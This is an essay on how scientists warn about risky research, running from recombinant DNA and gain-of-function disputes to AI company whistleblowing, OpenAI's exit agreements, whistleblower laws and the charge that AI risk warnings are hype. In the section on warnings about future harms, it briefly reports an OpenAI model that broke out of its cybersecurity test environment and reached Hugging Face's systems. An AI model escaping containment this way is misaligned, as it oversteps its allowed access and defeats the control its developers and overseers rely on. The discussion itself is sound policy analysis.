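The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued its guidelines on recombinant DNA research in June 1976. The same day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on a containment laboratory that Harvard wanted to build. The mayor had asked in the press whether this was "the answer to Dr. Frankenstein's dream". The council suspended the riskier experiments for several months and appointed a board of residents, including an engineer and a social worker, to study them. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) reports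 that after 75 hours of testimony the board let the research go ahead, under somewhat stricter rules than the NIH's. Park and Thacher wrote for the activist group Science for the People and would have preferred a tougher result, but the episode suggests that non-scientists could hear about a danger without banning the work.

Congress looked more threatening. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), one proposal would have punished violations of the guidelines with prison and fines of up to $50,000. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a licensing commission with a majority of non-scientists, and by 1978 members had introduced 16 bills. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) recounts that New York's legislature passed its own restrictive bill, which the governor vetoed in 1977 after intense lobbying by biologists.

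Sidney Udenfriend, who ran a drug company's research institute and sat on the NIH's advisory committee, openly worried that if non-scientists could question this research, biologists would open themselves up to "all kinds of things" (quoted by Park and Thacher). He was objecting to the precedent, so his objection would have applied equally to dangerous and harmless experiments.

Sinsheimer later explained this attitude sympathetically. He said that scientists depend on money from politicians who do not understand their work but trust that it will bring benefits. Scientists are alarmed by anything that might weaken that trust, so they "don't want to hear anything that could be construed as negative". Fredrickson (1991), a former director of the NIH, similarly argues in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that biologists had flourished because the government let them regulate themselves, and that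 they put this freedom at risk by restraining themselves in public.

Berg found the politics miserable. Asked on television in March 1977 whether he regretted speaking out, he said it had been right at the time but that he didn't know what he would do if he had to decide again. He told one senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous", and told another that he opposed any law on the research, "whether federal, state or local" (Berg, 1979). He had asked scientists to restrain themselves but had never asked for a statute, so opposing one was not much of a reversal. By early 1978 he could also point to more than 250 studies with no sign of harm. In old age he was proud of Asilomar, though he thought he and his colleagues had "bungled things".

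Watson repudiated the pause. He called it "a silly emotional response" of which scientists should be ashamed, and compared it with the rush to build fallout shelters for a nuclear war that never came. Time's *Doomsday* reports that he called the critics "kooks", "shits" and "incompetents". One of those critics, George Wald, had also won a Nobel Prize. Bernard Davis, a Harvard microbiologist, said that people who feared an escaped plague were either hysterics or trying to wreck the field. He argued that microbiologists had long handled contagious germs safely and that it is very hard for a harmless microbe to become dangerous, and he was confident enough to offer to drink recombinant DNA.

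### Sinsheimer and Chargaff

Sinsheimer at first thought the new experiments no more hazardous than other laboratory work. He changed his mind because biologists were putting random pieces of DNA of unknown function into a species of bacterium that lives inside people. If one of these bacteria turned out to be harmful and escaped, nobody could recall it. He suggested switching to an organism that could not survive in ordinary conditions, or confining the work at first to about ten high-security laboratories.

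Many colleagues were upset with Sinsheimer, mainly, he thought, because his statements might lead to legislation, which would be harder to undo than an NIH committee's guidelines. Berg (1976) criticised him in a letter for campaigning against the research while seeking money for a Caltech laboratory to do it in. Sinsheimer answered that a chairman had to support his colleagues' research as long as it followed the national rules, and could not impose stricter ones on his own authority.

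Sinsheimer's allies also caused him trouble. Religious protesters broke into a National Academy of Sciences meeting where he was speaking and called genetic research blasphemous. The activist Jeremy Rifkin argued that moving genes between species was immoral. Sinsheimer found such positions close to absurd and said they "didn't help me at all". Colleagues who disliked his warning could now associate it with theirs. Time magazine similarly called his concern partly philosophical and perhaps even mystical, though he had invited this a little by talking about an "evolutionary barrier" between species.

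Sinsheimer suffered only modestly for speaking out, but like Rajan, he was unusually well protected. In 1977 he became chancellor of the University of California, Santa Cruz, and he said he had been happy at Caltech until he left. In 1985 he organised a workshop that helped launch the Human Genome Project, the effort to read all human DNA.

Erwin Chargaff had less goodwill to draw on. His measurements of DNA had given Watson and Francis Crick an essential clue to its structure, and by the 1970s he was a retired Columbia professor who wrote fierce essays against genetic engineering. He asked whether scientists had the right to counteract "the evolutionary wisdom of millions of years" to satisfy their curiosity. According to forum's *Er überforderte die Welt der Naturwissenschaft* (2015), people in the field had long seen him as a man who fouled his own nest, a charge of disloyalty that didn't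 address whether he was right.

Even Sinsheimer, who shared some of Chargaff's worries, described him as "very embittered" about not sharing Watson and Crick's Nobel Prize. Chargaff may have been bitter, but his feelings did not affect whether a modified bacterium could survive in the gut.

### The harms that did not appear

Two discoveries in the late 1970s reassured Sinsheimer. The laboratory strains of *E. coli* were too weak to compete with wild bacteria. Biologists also found that most genes of higher organisms contain interruptions that bacteria cannot edit out, so an unedited animal gene in a bacterium will almost certainly produce nothing meaningful. The NIH relaxed its rules in 1978 and again in 1980, and soon made them voluntary. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reported no documented hazard to public health after twenty years and millions of experiments.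 Berg and Singer added that genes also move between species in nature, which weakened Chargaff's objection.

Davis was right about the danger, and the people who had wanted a ban were wrong. It is harder to say whether the original warning was a mistake, because nobody in 1974 knew about the interrupted genes. Sinsheimer thought his position had been reasonable on the evidence of the time, that the guidelines would not have contained a serious hazard, and that "we were lucky". Berg and Singer gave more credit to the scientists' openness, which they believed had helped avoid restrictive national laws. Laboratories also adopted some safer habits that were worth having whatever the risk. Before the dispute, biologists had sucked up bacterial cultures by mouth and poured them down the sink.

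### Making viruses more dangerous

The argument resumed in 2011 over a narrower kind of experiment, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Work that gives a germ new or stronger abilities is called gain-of-function research. Supporters say it shows which changes in wild viruses to watch for. Critics, including the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, answer that safer methods can provide most of that knowledge and that an escaped virus could start a pandemic.

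Flu researchers paused such experiments for about a year from January 2012. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding some gain-of-function work on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It resumed funding in December 2017, with a special review of the riskiest proposals. So when Covid-19 appeared in Wuhan, a Chinese city with a leading coronavirus laboratory, virologists already knew how much trouble even a suspected accident could cause them.

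### The Lancet letter

On 19 February 2020 *The Lancet*, a British medical journal, published a statement by 27 scientists in support of their Chinese colleagues. They condemned "conspiracy theories" that the COVID-19 virus did not have a natural origin, and said that such theories spread fear and prejudice. The statement cited genetic studies as evidence. But the label was too broad, because it covered both people who claimed that China had built a weapon and people who asked whether a researcher had caught a virus at work. Accidents of the second kind had happened before with SARS.

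The signatories declared no competing interests. Peter Daszak, one of the 27, was president of EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that had passed NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for research on bat coronaviruses. Emails that the campaign group US Right to Know obtained later that year showed that he had drafted the statement and did not want readers to identify it with any one organisation. In June 2021 *The Lancet* published a fuller disclosure from him. The lack of disclosure in the original statement deprived readers of a reason to check the claim more carefully, although his interest did not make the statement false and the other signatories may have fully agreed with it.

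Alina Chan, a molecular biologist at the Broad Institute in Massachusetts, was among the first scientists to argue publicly that a laboratory accident deserved investigation. President Trump had promoted the idea of a laboratory origin in the spring of 2020, while people were harassing Asian Americans over the virus. Chan told NBC News in June 2021 that colleagues had kept quiet because they were more afraid of being associated with Trump and becoming "a tool for racists" than of leaving the question alone. As an advocate for an investigation, she could have overestimated how many people silently agreed with her, but the timing of a letter in *Science* fits her account. In May 2021, four months after Trump left office, she and 17 other scientists wrote that both a natural and a laboratory origin remained possible. One of them, Michael Worobey, later published some of the main evidence for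 a natural origin, so signing the letter did not mean favouring a laboratory origin.

In March 2020, Kristian Andersen and four co-authors wrote in *Nature Medicine* that they did not find any laboratory-based scenario plausible for the origin of the COVID-19 virus. In private messages that a congressional committee released in 2023, Andersen had called a laboratory escape "so friggin' likely" at the start of February, and another author had worried about the uproar if anyone serious accused China of even an accident. The authors say they changed their minds as new data came in, including related viruses from pangolins, and scientists often change their minds within weeks during an outbreak. Still, Andersen was privately expressing some doubt in April, after the paper had appeared. The messages show that the authors were thinking about political consequences, but they don't show that those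 consequences decided what the authors wrote.

### What is known about the origin

The evidence for a natural origin comes largely from the Huanan market in Wuhan, which sold live wild animals. Many of the earliest known patients had worked there or lived nearby. Swabs from its stalls contained the virus, and some also contained genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch it. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and critics suspect that doctors found more cases around it because they were looking there.

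The case for an accident starts with the Wuhan institute's large collection of bat coronaviruses. In 2018, EcoHealth, the institute and American partners also asked a Pentagon research agency to fund work that included inserting a type of cleavage site into such viruses. The virus that causes Covid-19 has a site of this type, which helps it enter human cells. The agency rejected the proposal, and there is no public evidence that the institute did the work or that it held the virus or a close enough ancestor before the outbreak.

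In June 2025 an expert group advising the World Health Organization concluded that the available evidence on the origin of COVID-19 leaned towards a spillover from animals. The group could not exclude a laboratory accident, because China had not shared the records needed to investigate one. American intelligence agencies are divided. The CIA said in January 2025, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely. Several other agencies favoured a natural origin, also with low confidence.

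### The pressure reverses

Virologists soon faced pressure from the other direction. In April 2020 the NIH cancelled EcoHealth's coronavirus grant, a week after a reporter asked Trump about it. Seventy-seven Nobel laureates protested that politics had overridden scientific review. In January 2025 the US health department barred EcoHealth and Daszak from federal funding for five years, after a long inquiry found they had failed to supervise the Wuhan work and report on it properly. The first decision looks much more like punishment than the second, though officials might have examined a lesser-known group less closely.

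Many more scientists received threats. *Nature* surveyed 321 scientists in 2021 who had spoken to the media about Covid-19, and 15 per cent said they had received death threats. The respondents chose whether to answer, and they had discussed topics ranging from vaccines to masks, so the figure does not measure hostility over the virus's origin alone. But a virologist who thought the market evidence was strong now had reasons to keep quiet, as Chan's colleagues had in 2020.

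Oversight became tighter and less settled. In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy on risky research with pathogens, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, Trump signed an order to replace it. The order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it elsewhere until new rules were ready. The White House science office had 120 days to write them and missed the September deadline. Meanwhile the NIH halted dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis, and researchers disputed whether all of them were dangerous. This resembled what biologists had feared in 1977, a broad restriction written by politicians who no longer trusted them. Biologists' reluctance in 2020 to discuss the possibility of a laboratory accident may have contributed to that distrust, although Trump's supporters had other grievances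 against public health experts.

### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody had yet made. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, and life uses mostly one form of each. Proteins, for example, consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise and break down germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. If it found enough food it could digest, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

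The authors thought such a bacterium was at least a decade away. They asked researchers not to make one, and funders not to pay for the attempt, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

The group included two Nobel laureates and several people who build artificial cells. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. As with Berg in 1974, critics could hardly accuse her of ignorance or of wanting to wreck the field. But Berg's group had asked colleagues to stop using a technique that laboratories everywhere wanted to use immediately, whereas hardly anyone's job, grant or company depended on mirror bacteria, and no political party had a position on them. The group also said that work on individual mirror molecules should continue, since these may make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

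Grace noted in 2015 that eminent biologists had led at Asilomar, whereas AI researchers rarely led efforts on AI risk. Many eminent AI researchers have since spoken up, but they are warning about systems that companies already sell.

The mirror-life warning was easier to give and to accept because it affected little current research, which is a reason not to treat the broad agreement as proof that the danger is real. Scientists have disagreed where the restrictions would affect current research. Some chemists want to build a mirror version of the ribosome, the molecular machine that assembles proteins, because it could produce mirror drugs in quantity. It would also be a large step towards a mirror bacterium, and scientists disagree about whether anyone should build the mirror ribosome.

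## Contracts, shares and careers inside AI companies

Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the few companies that build and sell it, whereas hardly anyone's job depended on mirror bacteria. These employees see test results and launch decisions long before outsiders do. They have signed confidentiality agreements, they may hold shares worth more than their savings, and their next job could easily be at one of their employer's rivals.

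Many of them also like the people they would be criticising. In the blog post *Openness on OpenAI*, Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked with the company, described its staff as "smart and earnest and dead serious" about getting AI right, though he admitted that he had mostly dealt with people who cared about safety. Someone with colleagues like that may prefer to argue with them in private, out of loyalty rather than fear, but outsiders still don't hear the criticism.

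### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. According to the passage that Willison (2024) reproduced, it barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from even admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned.

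Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused. He risked nearly $2 million by doing so, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an article by advocates of stronger protection.

A threat like this can work even if the company never carries it out. Suppose a former employee with $2 million in equity thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of losing it after a critical interview. The interview has an expected cost of $100,000, and few people would give up that much to be quoted in a newspaper. The threat adds a large financial penalty to the reputational penalty that Kuran describes.

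The ban on mentioning the agreement meant that outsiders could not tell a former employee who had no complaints from one who had promised not to voice any. It also made it hard for departing staff to find out whether anyone had refused to sign, and what had happened to those who had.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He called the clause embarrassing and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have", in a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

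Vox then published company documents bearing the signatures of Altman and Kwon. One was a separation letter, signed by Kwon, that told departing staff to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units, according to an excerpt on Hasnain's blog. Executives sign many papers they don't read closely, so the signatures don't prove that either man knew what the clause did. But the letter was short and clear, which makes it harder to believe that nobody senior noticed for five years.

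OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so staff who wanted to sell depended on sales that the company arranged. Vox also reported that when some people objected to the threat of losing their equity, the company warned that it could exclude them from those sales. They would then still own their shares, but the shares would be worth little because they could not sell them.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company also dropped the ban on criticism from those papers and released former staff from it, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, also removed such terms from its standard agreements. It said it would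 not enforce existing ones against employees who raised safety concerns, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in the industry.

In July 2024 anonymous whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, asked Altman how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities and how often the company had agreed. According to Press Herald (2024), a spokesperson replied that OpenAI's whistleblower policy protected reports to any government agency and that the company had voided the non-disparagement terms in May. Both sides could have been right, since a policy may permit a report that an employee's contract appears to forbid, and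 an anxious employee would probably have followed the contract.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies know much more about the risks than they tell governments, and that employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

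- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money that people have already earned;
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to let staff raise concerns publicly too, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other routes have failed.

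The signers qualified the last demand, accepting that once a good anonymous process existed, people should use it first, and that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily.

Six of the thirteen signatories were anonymous, including all four who then worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any AI company to sign by name. The other two anonymous signatories were former OpenAI employees, although the company had announced twelve days earlier that it was releasing most former staff from their promises not to criticize it. These two may have had mutual agreements, held unsold shares or not wanted the attention.

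Four people is a very small share of a company that had more than a thousand staff, though under the threshold models little can be inferred from that about how many others agreed with them. The letter also gave few specifics, as the headline of Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested. Confidentiality agreements could explain the vagueness, but so could a lack of anything specific to report, and readers could not tell which.

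The Decoder reported that OpenAI responded by pointing to an anonymous integrity hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee. Altman sat on the committee, so this might not have reassured an employee with a complaint about him.

### Why companies keep secrets

AI companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A rival that learns how a company trained its latest model can save a lot of money. A foreign government that steals the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, gets the model itself. Details of how to defeat a model's safeguards could help someone build a weapon. Politicians have been asking for tighter security. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in September 2026, that would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they vet staff and guard against insiders.

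These reasons support the promises not to disclose information that are standard at technology companies, but they don't support a promise not to criticise. Someone who says "I think this company is reckless" tells a spy nothing useful, and may be relying only on public facts. Companies more often defend non-disparagement terms as part of a bargain in which a departing employee accepts money and both sides avoid a public quarrel. OpenAI's version was a poor bargain for employees because the company was offering equity they had already earned.

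The distinction is harder to apply when the worrying fact is confidential. An employee who has seen a model fail a dangerous-capability test cannot explain the worry without describing the result. Reporting the result to a regulator with secure systems would protect the public while keeping the result confidential, which is one reason the signers wanted an outside body to receive such reports.

### Disputed departures

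In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team for controlling highly advanced AI, over an alleged leak. That June he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. He also said the company had told him that a memo he sent to the board about poor security was a major reason he was fired rather than warned. OpenAI denied that raising concerns with the board had led to his departure. By his own account he shared an internal document, which gave the company a reason to dismiss him apart from the memo, but the dispute is over whether it would have dismissed someone else for the same thing.

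OpenAI's dismissal of a senior safety executive in January 2026 is even harder to judge. The company fired her within weeks of her objecting to a planned "adult mode" and raising concerns about child safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex. She flatly denies the allegation. The timing is suspicious, but an ordinary reason is also possible, as with the nuclear critics on Martin's list. Outsiders would need to see the complaint against her and know how OpenAI had handled similar ones, and privacy rules give a company a legitimate reason not to publish either.

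Gofman and Tamplin's case was clearer only because the AEC's paper on taking action against them survived. No comparable document has appeared for the January dismissal. But colleagues can become more cautious without proof, so even a company that acted fairly could end up with staff who are less willing to speak up.

People's motives for resigning are less open to dispute, because they give the reason themselves. William Saunders (2024) told a Senate committee that he had left OpenAI because he had "lost faith" that it would make responsible decisions about AGI by itself. He gave up a well-paid job over that belief, though this doesn't show that he was right. OpenAI had told senators a few weeks earlier that it was committed to rigorous safety protocols at every stage, as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported.

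### Research that a company would rather not publish

Companies also control what their researchers publish. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 and wrote that the constraints on publishing had become too much for him. He said so many people scrutinised what OpenAI published that he found it hard to write about everything he considered important. He added that some constraints were reasonable in industry and that he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules.

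Wired reported that when Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, left in 2025, he told colleagues that his team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm. Other people told Wired that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harm. Kwon answered in an internal message that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that as a company putting AI into the world it also had to build solutions. That is a sensible view of a company's duties, but it doesn't justify withholding findings, since other people might also build solutions if they knew about the problem.

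These disputes are more like the AEC's editing of reactor reports than like a dismissal. They are hard to judge from outside because companies also choose not to publish plenty of work that is just unfinished or dull.

### Whether staff trust the official channels

There is little evidence on how AI company staff see all this. *Call on AI Companies*, part of an AIWI campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former insiders. Many did not know, understand or trust their company's system for reporting concerns. One had little idea of the procedures and said "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". If just asking how to report a problem marks someone as a likely troublemaker, even an excellent system could go unused.

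These conversations were not a survey and produced no percentages, and people with complaints are more likely to talk to a group that supports whistleblowers. AIWI has since set up an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey asks about awareness of concerns and barriers to speaking up, and includes trivial questions that only real insiders should be able to answer. AIWI says it will publish a report. Respondents will still have chosen to take part, so a high figure for distrust might not represent staff as a whole.

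The written policies have improved. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI's earlier policy for giving few specific guarantees and for sending complaints through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. OpenAI revised the policy in January 2026, promising to protect people who raise concerns in good faith. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called it the most comprehensive among the leading AI companies, though AIWI had advised OpenAI on the changes. OpenAI fired the safety executive in the same month it revised the policy, and nobody outside the company can check whether it followed the policy in her case. This is a common problem when a company is responsible for enforcing its own promises.

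### What the law protects

Employees therefore also need protection that their employer doesn't control. As of December 2026, that protection depends heavily on where they work and exactly what they say.

| Law | Who it protects | Warnings it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees | Suspected violations of law | In force |
| California SB 53 | Staff at frontier AI developers who assess or manage critical safety risks | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or violations of SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
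| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, some contractors | Suspected violations, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | In force |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Much the same as New York | In force in this form since January 2025 |
| EU whistleblower directive and AI Act | Workers, former workers, contractors | Breaches of the AI Act, including ones that are very likely to happen | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |
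| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees, contractors | Security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Not passed |

SB 53, the best-known of these laws, is narrow. It covers people whose job is to deal with the most serious risks, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who finds a problem may not be covered. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fired safety executive's concern about children would probably not have qualified.

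SB 53 makes it easier for the employees it covers to prove that they were punished for a warning. They have to show that the warning contributed to the punishment, and the company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the warning. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

Senator Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025. It would let employees who suffered retaliation get their jobs back with double the lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the standalone bill quickly by unanimous consent, but it was still pending when Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For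 Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) appeared on 5 November. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Federal action could also remove whistleblower protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a House proposal would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with national rules. An earlier draft of the proposal contained its own whistleblower terms, so employees could gain or lose protection depending on the final wording.

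### Warnings about things that have not happened

A researcher may think that the model her company plans to train next year could escape its developers' control, but no law forbids the company from training it. If she tells a regulator, section 1102.5 does not protect her, because she isn't reporting a violation. The signers made this complaint in 2024, writing that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

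Sayidali and colleagues describe a real case in which an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity test broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had seen the danger beforehand and told the government.

The phrase "substantial and specific danger", which comes from the law protecting federal employees, is meant to fill this gap. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling The Washington Post that she had too few officers to keep people safe. In 2010 a federal appeals court held in her case that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could come and how serious it would be. A warning that a particular test is broken and that the model goes on sale next month might be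 strong on all three factors, while a warning that the whole industry is heading for disaster within ten years is strong only on seriousness.

There is a case for drawing the line there. If the law protected any prediction of disaster, an employee facing dismissal for poor work could make one, and a judge would have no way to assess it. But the line excludes some of the most important warnings, because people who worry about loss of control want to act before anyone can point to a specific failure.

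Lawmakers can narrow the gap by giving companies duties that apply earlier. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If our researcher's company has promised to run certain tests before training and then skips them, she can report that violation rather than a future catastrophe. The EU's AI Act has a similar effect because it requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks.

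Legal protection also depends on who hears the warning. The American laws in the table mostly protect reports to officials or to people inside the company, so the researcher could lose that protection by calling a journalist. The EU directive protects some public disclosures, for example when the public is in imminent danger or the authorities have failed to act. None of these laws gives employees everything the thirteen signers wanted.

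### Critics who kept their jobs

Some people in the industry warn openly and do well. AIWI reports that Nanda, who signed the 2024 letter under his own name, still works at Google DeepMind, where he runs a research team. Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, two of the former OpenAI employees who signed, now work at Anthropic. These cases count against the idea that the few large employers all shun known critics. Competition for skilled researchers may protect critics better than some of the laws do.

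Executives have also warned about the danger in public. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk that Krueger initiated, so it would be strange to call the subject taboo in their companies.

But an executive who says that AI in general could be dangerous is not accusing anyone in particular, and may even make the company look responsible, while an employee who says that the company skipped a specific test is accusing a manager. OpenAI's exit agreements restricted criticism of the company, not talk of extinction. Nanda's example is also less reassuring than it seems, because much of the public argument in 2024 was about OpenAI and he worked at another company. The four OpenAI employees chose not to sign their names, though they might have been just as safe if they had.

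## The charges of hype, distraction and false alarm

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, a technology their own companies were building. Some people found this alarming, since executives rarely criticize what they sell. Others suspected that the executives were promoting their technology, because warning that it could end the world also makes it sound powerful.

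Sceptics also say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing, and that false alarms do damage. All of these arguments concern the effects of warnings, so people can make them without ridiculing anyone, and each has some merit.

### Warnings as advertising

Investors and customers want the most capable technology. A company that says its next model might escape human control is also telling them that the model will be extraordinarily capable. Lawmakers who believe the warning will seek help from people who seem to understand the danger, many of whom work for the companies. The resulting rules may cost a large firm little but ruin a small rival. If all this is right, the largest companies profit from the fear they spread, and the public should discount what they say.

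A June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in Price's *Big bang, low bar* (2024), said that the spectre of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) describes technology "prophets" who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, argue that alarming claims by famous figures win them attention, political power and venture capital. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) attributes a business motive to only some of the factions in the debate.

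The argument also has supporters on the political right, but they reverse its claim about regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation that would suit it, whereas *Nature* had warned that the same kind of talk might prevent regulation. Both could be right if companies want weak rules that they help to write, but the theory is then hard to test because it fits either outcome.

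Companies did not invent the danger to sell AI, since the warnings came first. Wiener and Good published theirs around 1960, and Krueger was already worried when he arrived in Montreal in 2013, two years before OpenAI was founded. Fear of AI also helped create some of the companies, as OpenAI's founders were partly motivated by worry about what a less careful developer might build. Companies could still have found the danger useful later.

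Evidence that the warnings attract money is thin. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, cite a nearly eightfold rise in funding for generative AI, to $25.2 billion in 2023. They think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. That is simpler than supposing that the prospect of extinction attracted investors, but it doesn't rule out that the warnings had some effect on investment.

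The regulatory part of the argument fits some laws badly. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. The governor vetoed it. Anthropic supported SB 53, but that law puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it burdens Anthropic more than it burdens a start-up.

Even so, a sincere warning can serve a company's interests. The economist Bruce Yandle described how American bans on Sunday liquor sales suited both Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally when the shops were shut. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this to AI. He said the Baptists were worried researchers and the bootleggers were executives who wanted protection from competitors. One person can be both. In November 2026 Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that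 "superintelligence is arriving" and that people might lose control of it, as reported in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The first claim could serve as advertising. But Wang also said that the whole industry probably had to depart from its default path, which would require Meta to give something up if it acted on it.

A warning is more credible when the speaker loses something by giving it. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, for example, is hard to explain as marketing. Self-interest can also encourage silence. Swoboda and colleagues point out that executives in tobacco and energy usually played down the dangers of their products.

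### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction take legislators' limited time and foundations' limited money away from people AI is harming today. People are already using AI to make fake pornography of real women, and biased systems influence decisions about people's lives. The victims often have little power. Extinction makes a better headline, and an AI company may prefer discussing a machine that doesn't exist yet to discussing a fault in the one it is selling.

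Swoboda and colleagues list several people who have made versions of the argument, including the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell, and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, also said that current problems deserved full attention. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a British House of Lords committee that called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. The committee added that it could not rule out a catastrophe and had few early-warning signs to rely on. It disagreed with the fears without stigmatizing them, because a worried reader could tell what it thought and why.

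Swoboda and colleagues test the argument by breaking it into steps. Talk of existential risk supposedly increases hype, lets executives dominate policy discussions and companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The researchers find little evidence for most of these steps. The California governor who vetoed SB 1047 also signed bills against deepfakes, and President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses.

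Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so a sceptic may want to check the reasoning closely. The examples show that politicians kept working on present harms, but not whether they would have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction. The paper concedes that some choices involve a trade-off. Removing biased material from training data, for instance, might do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

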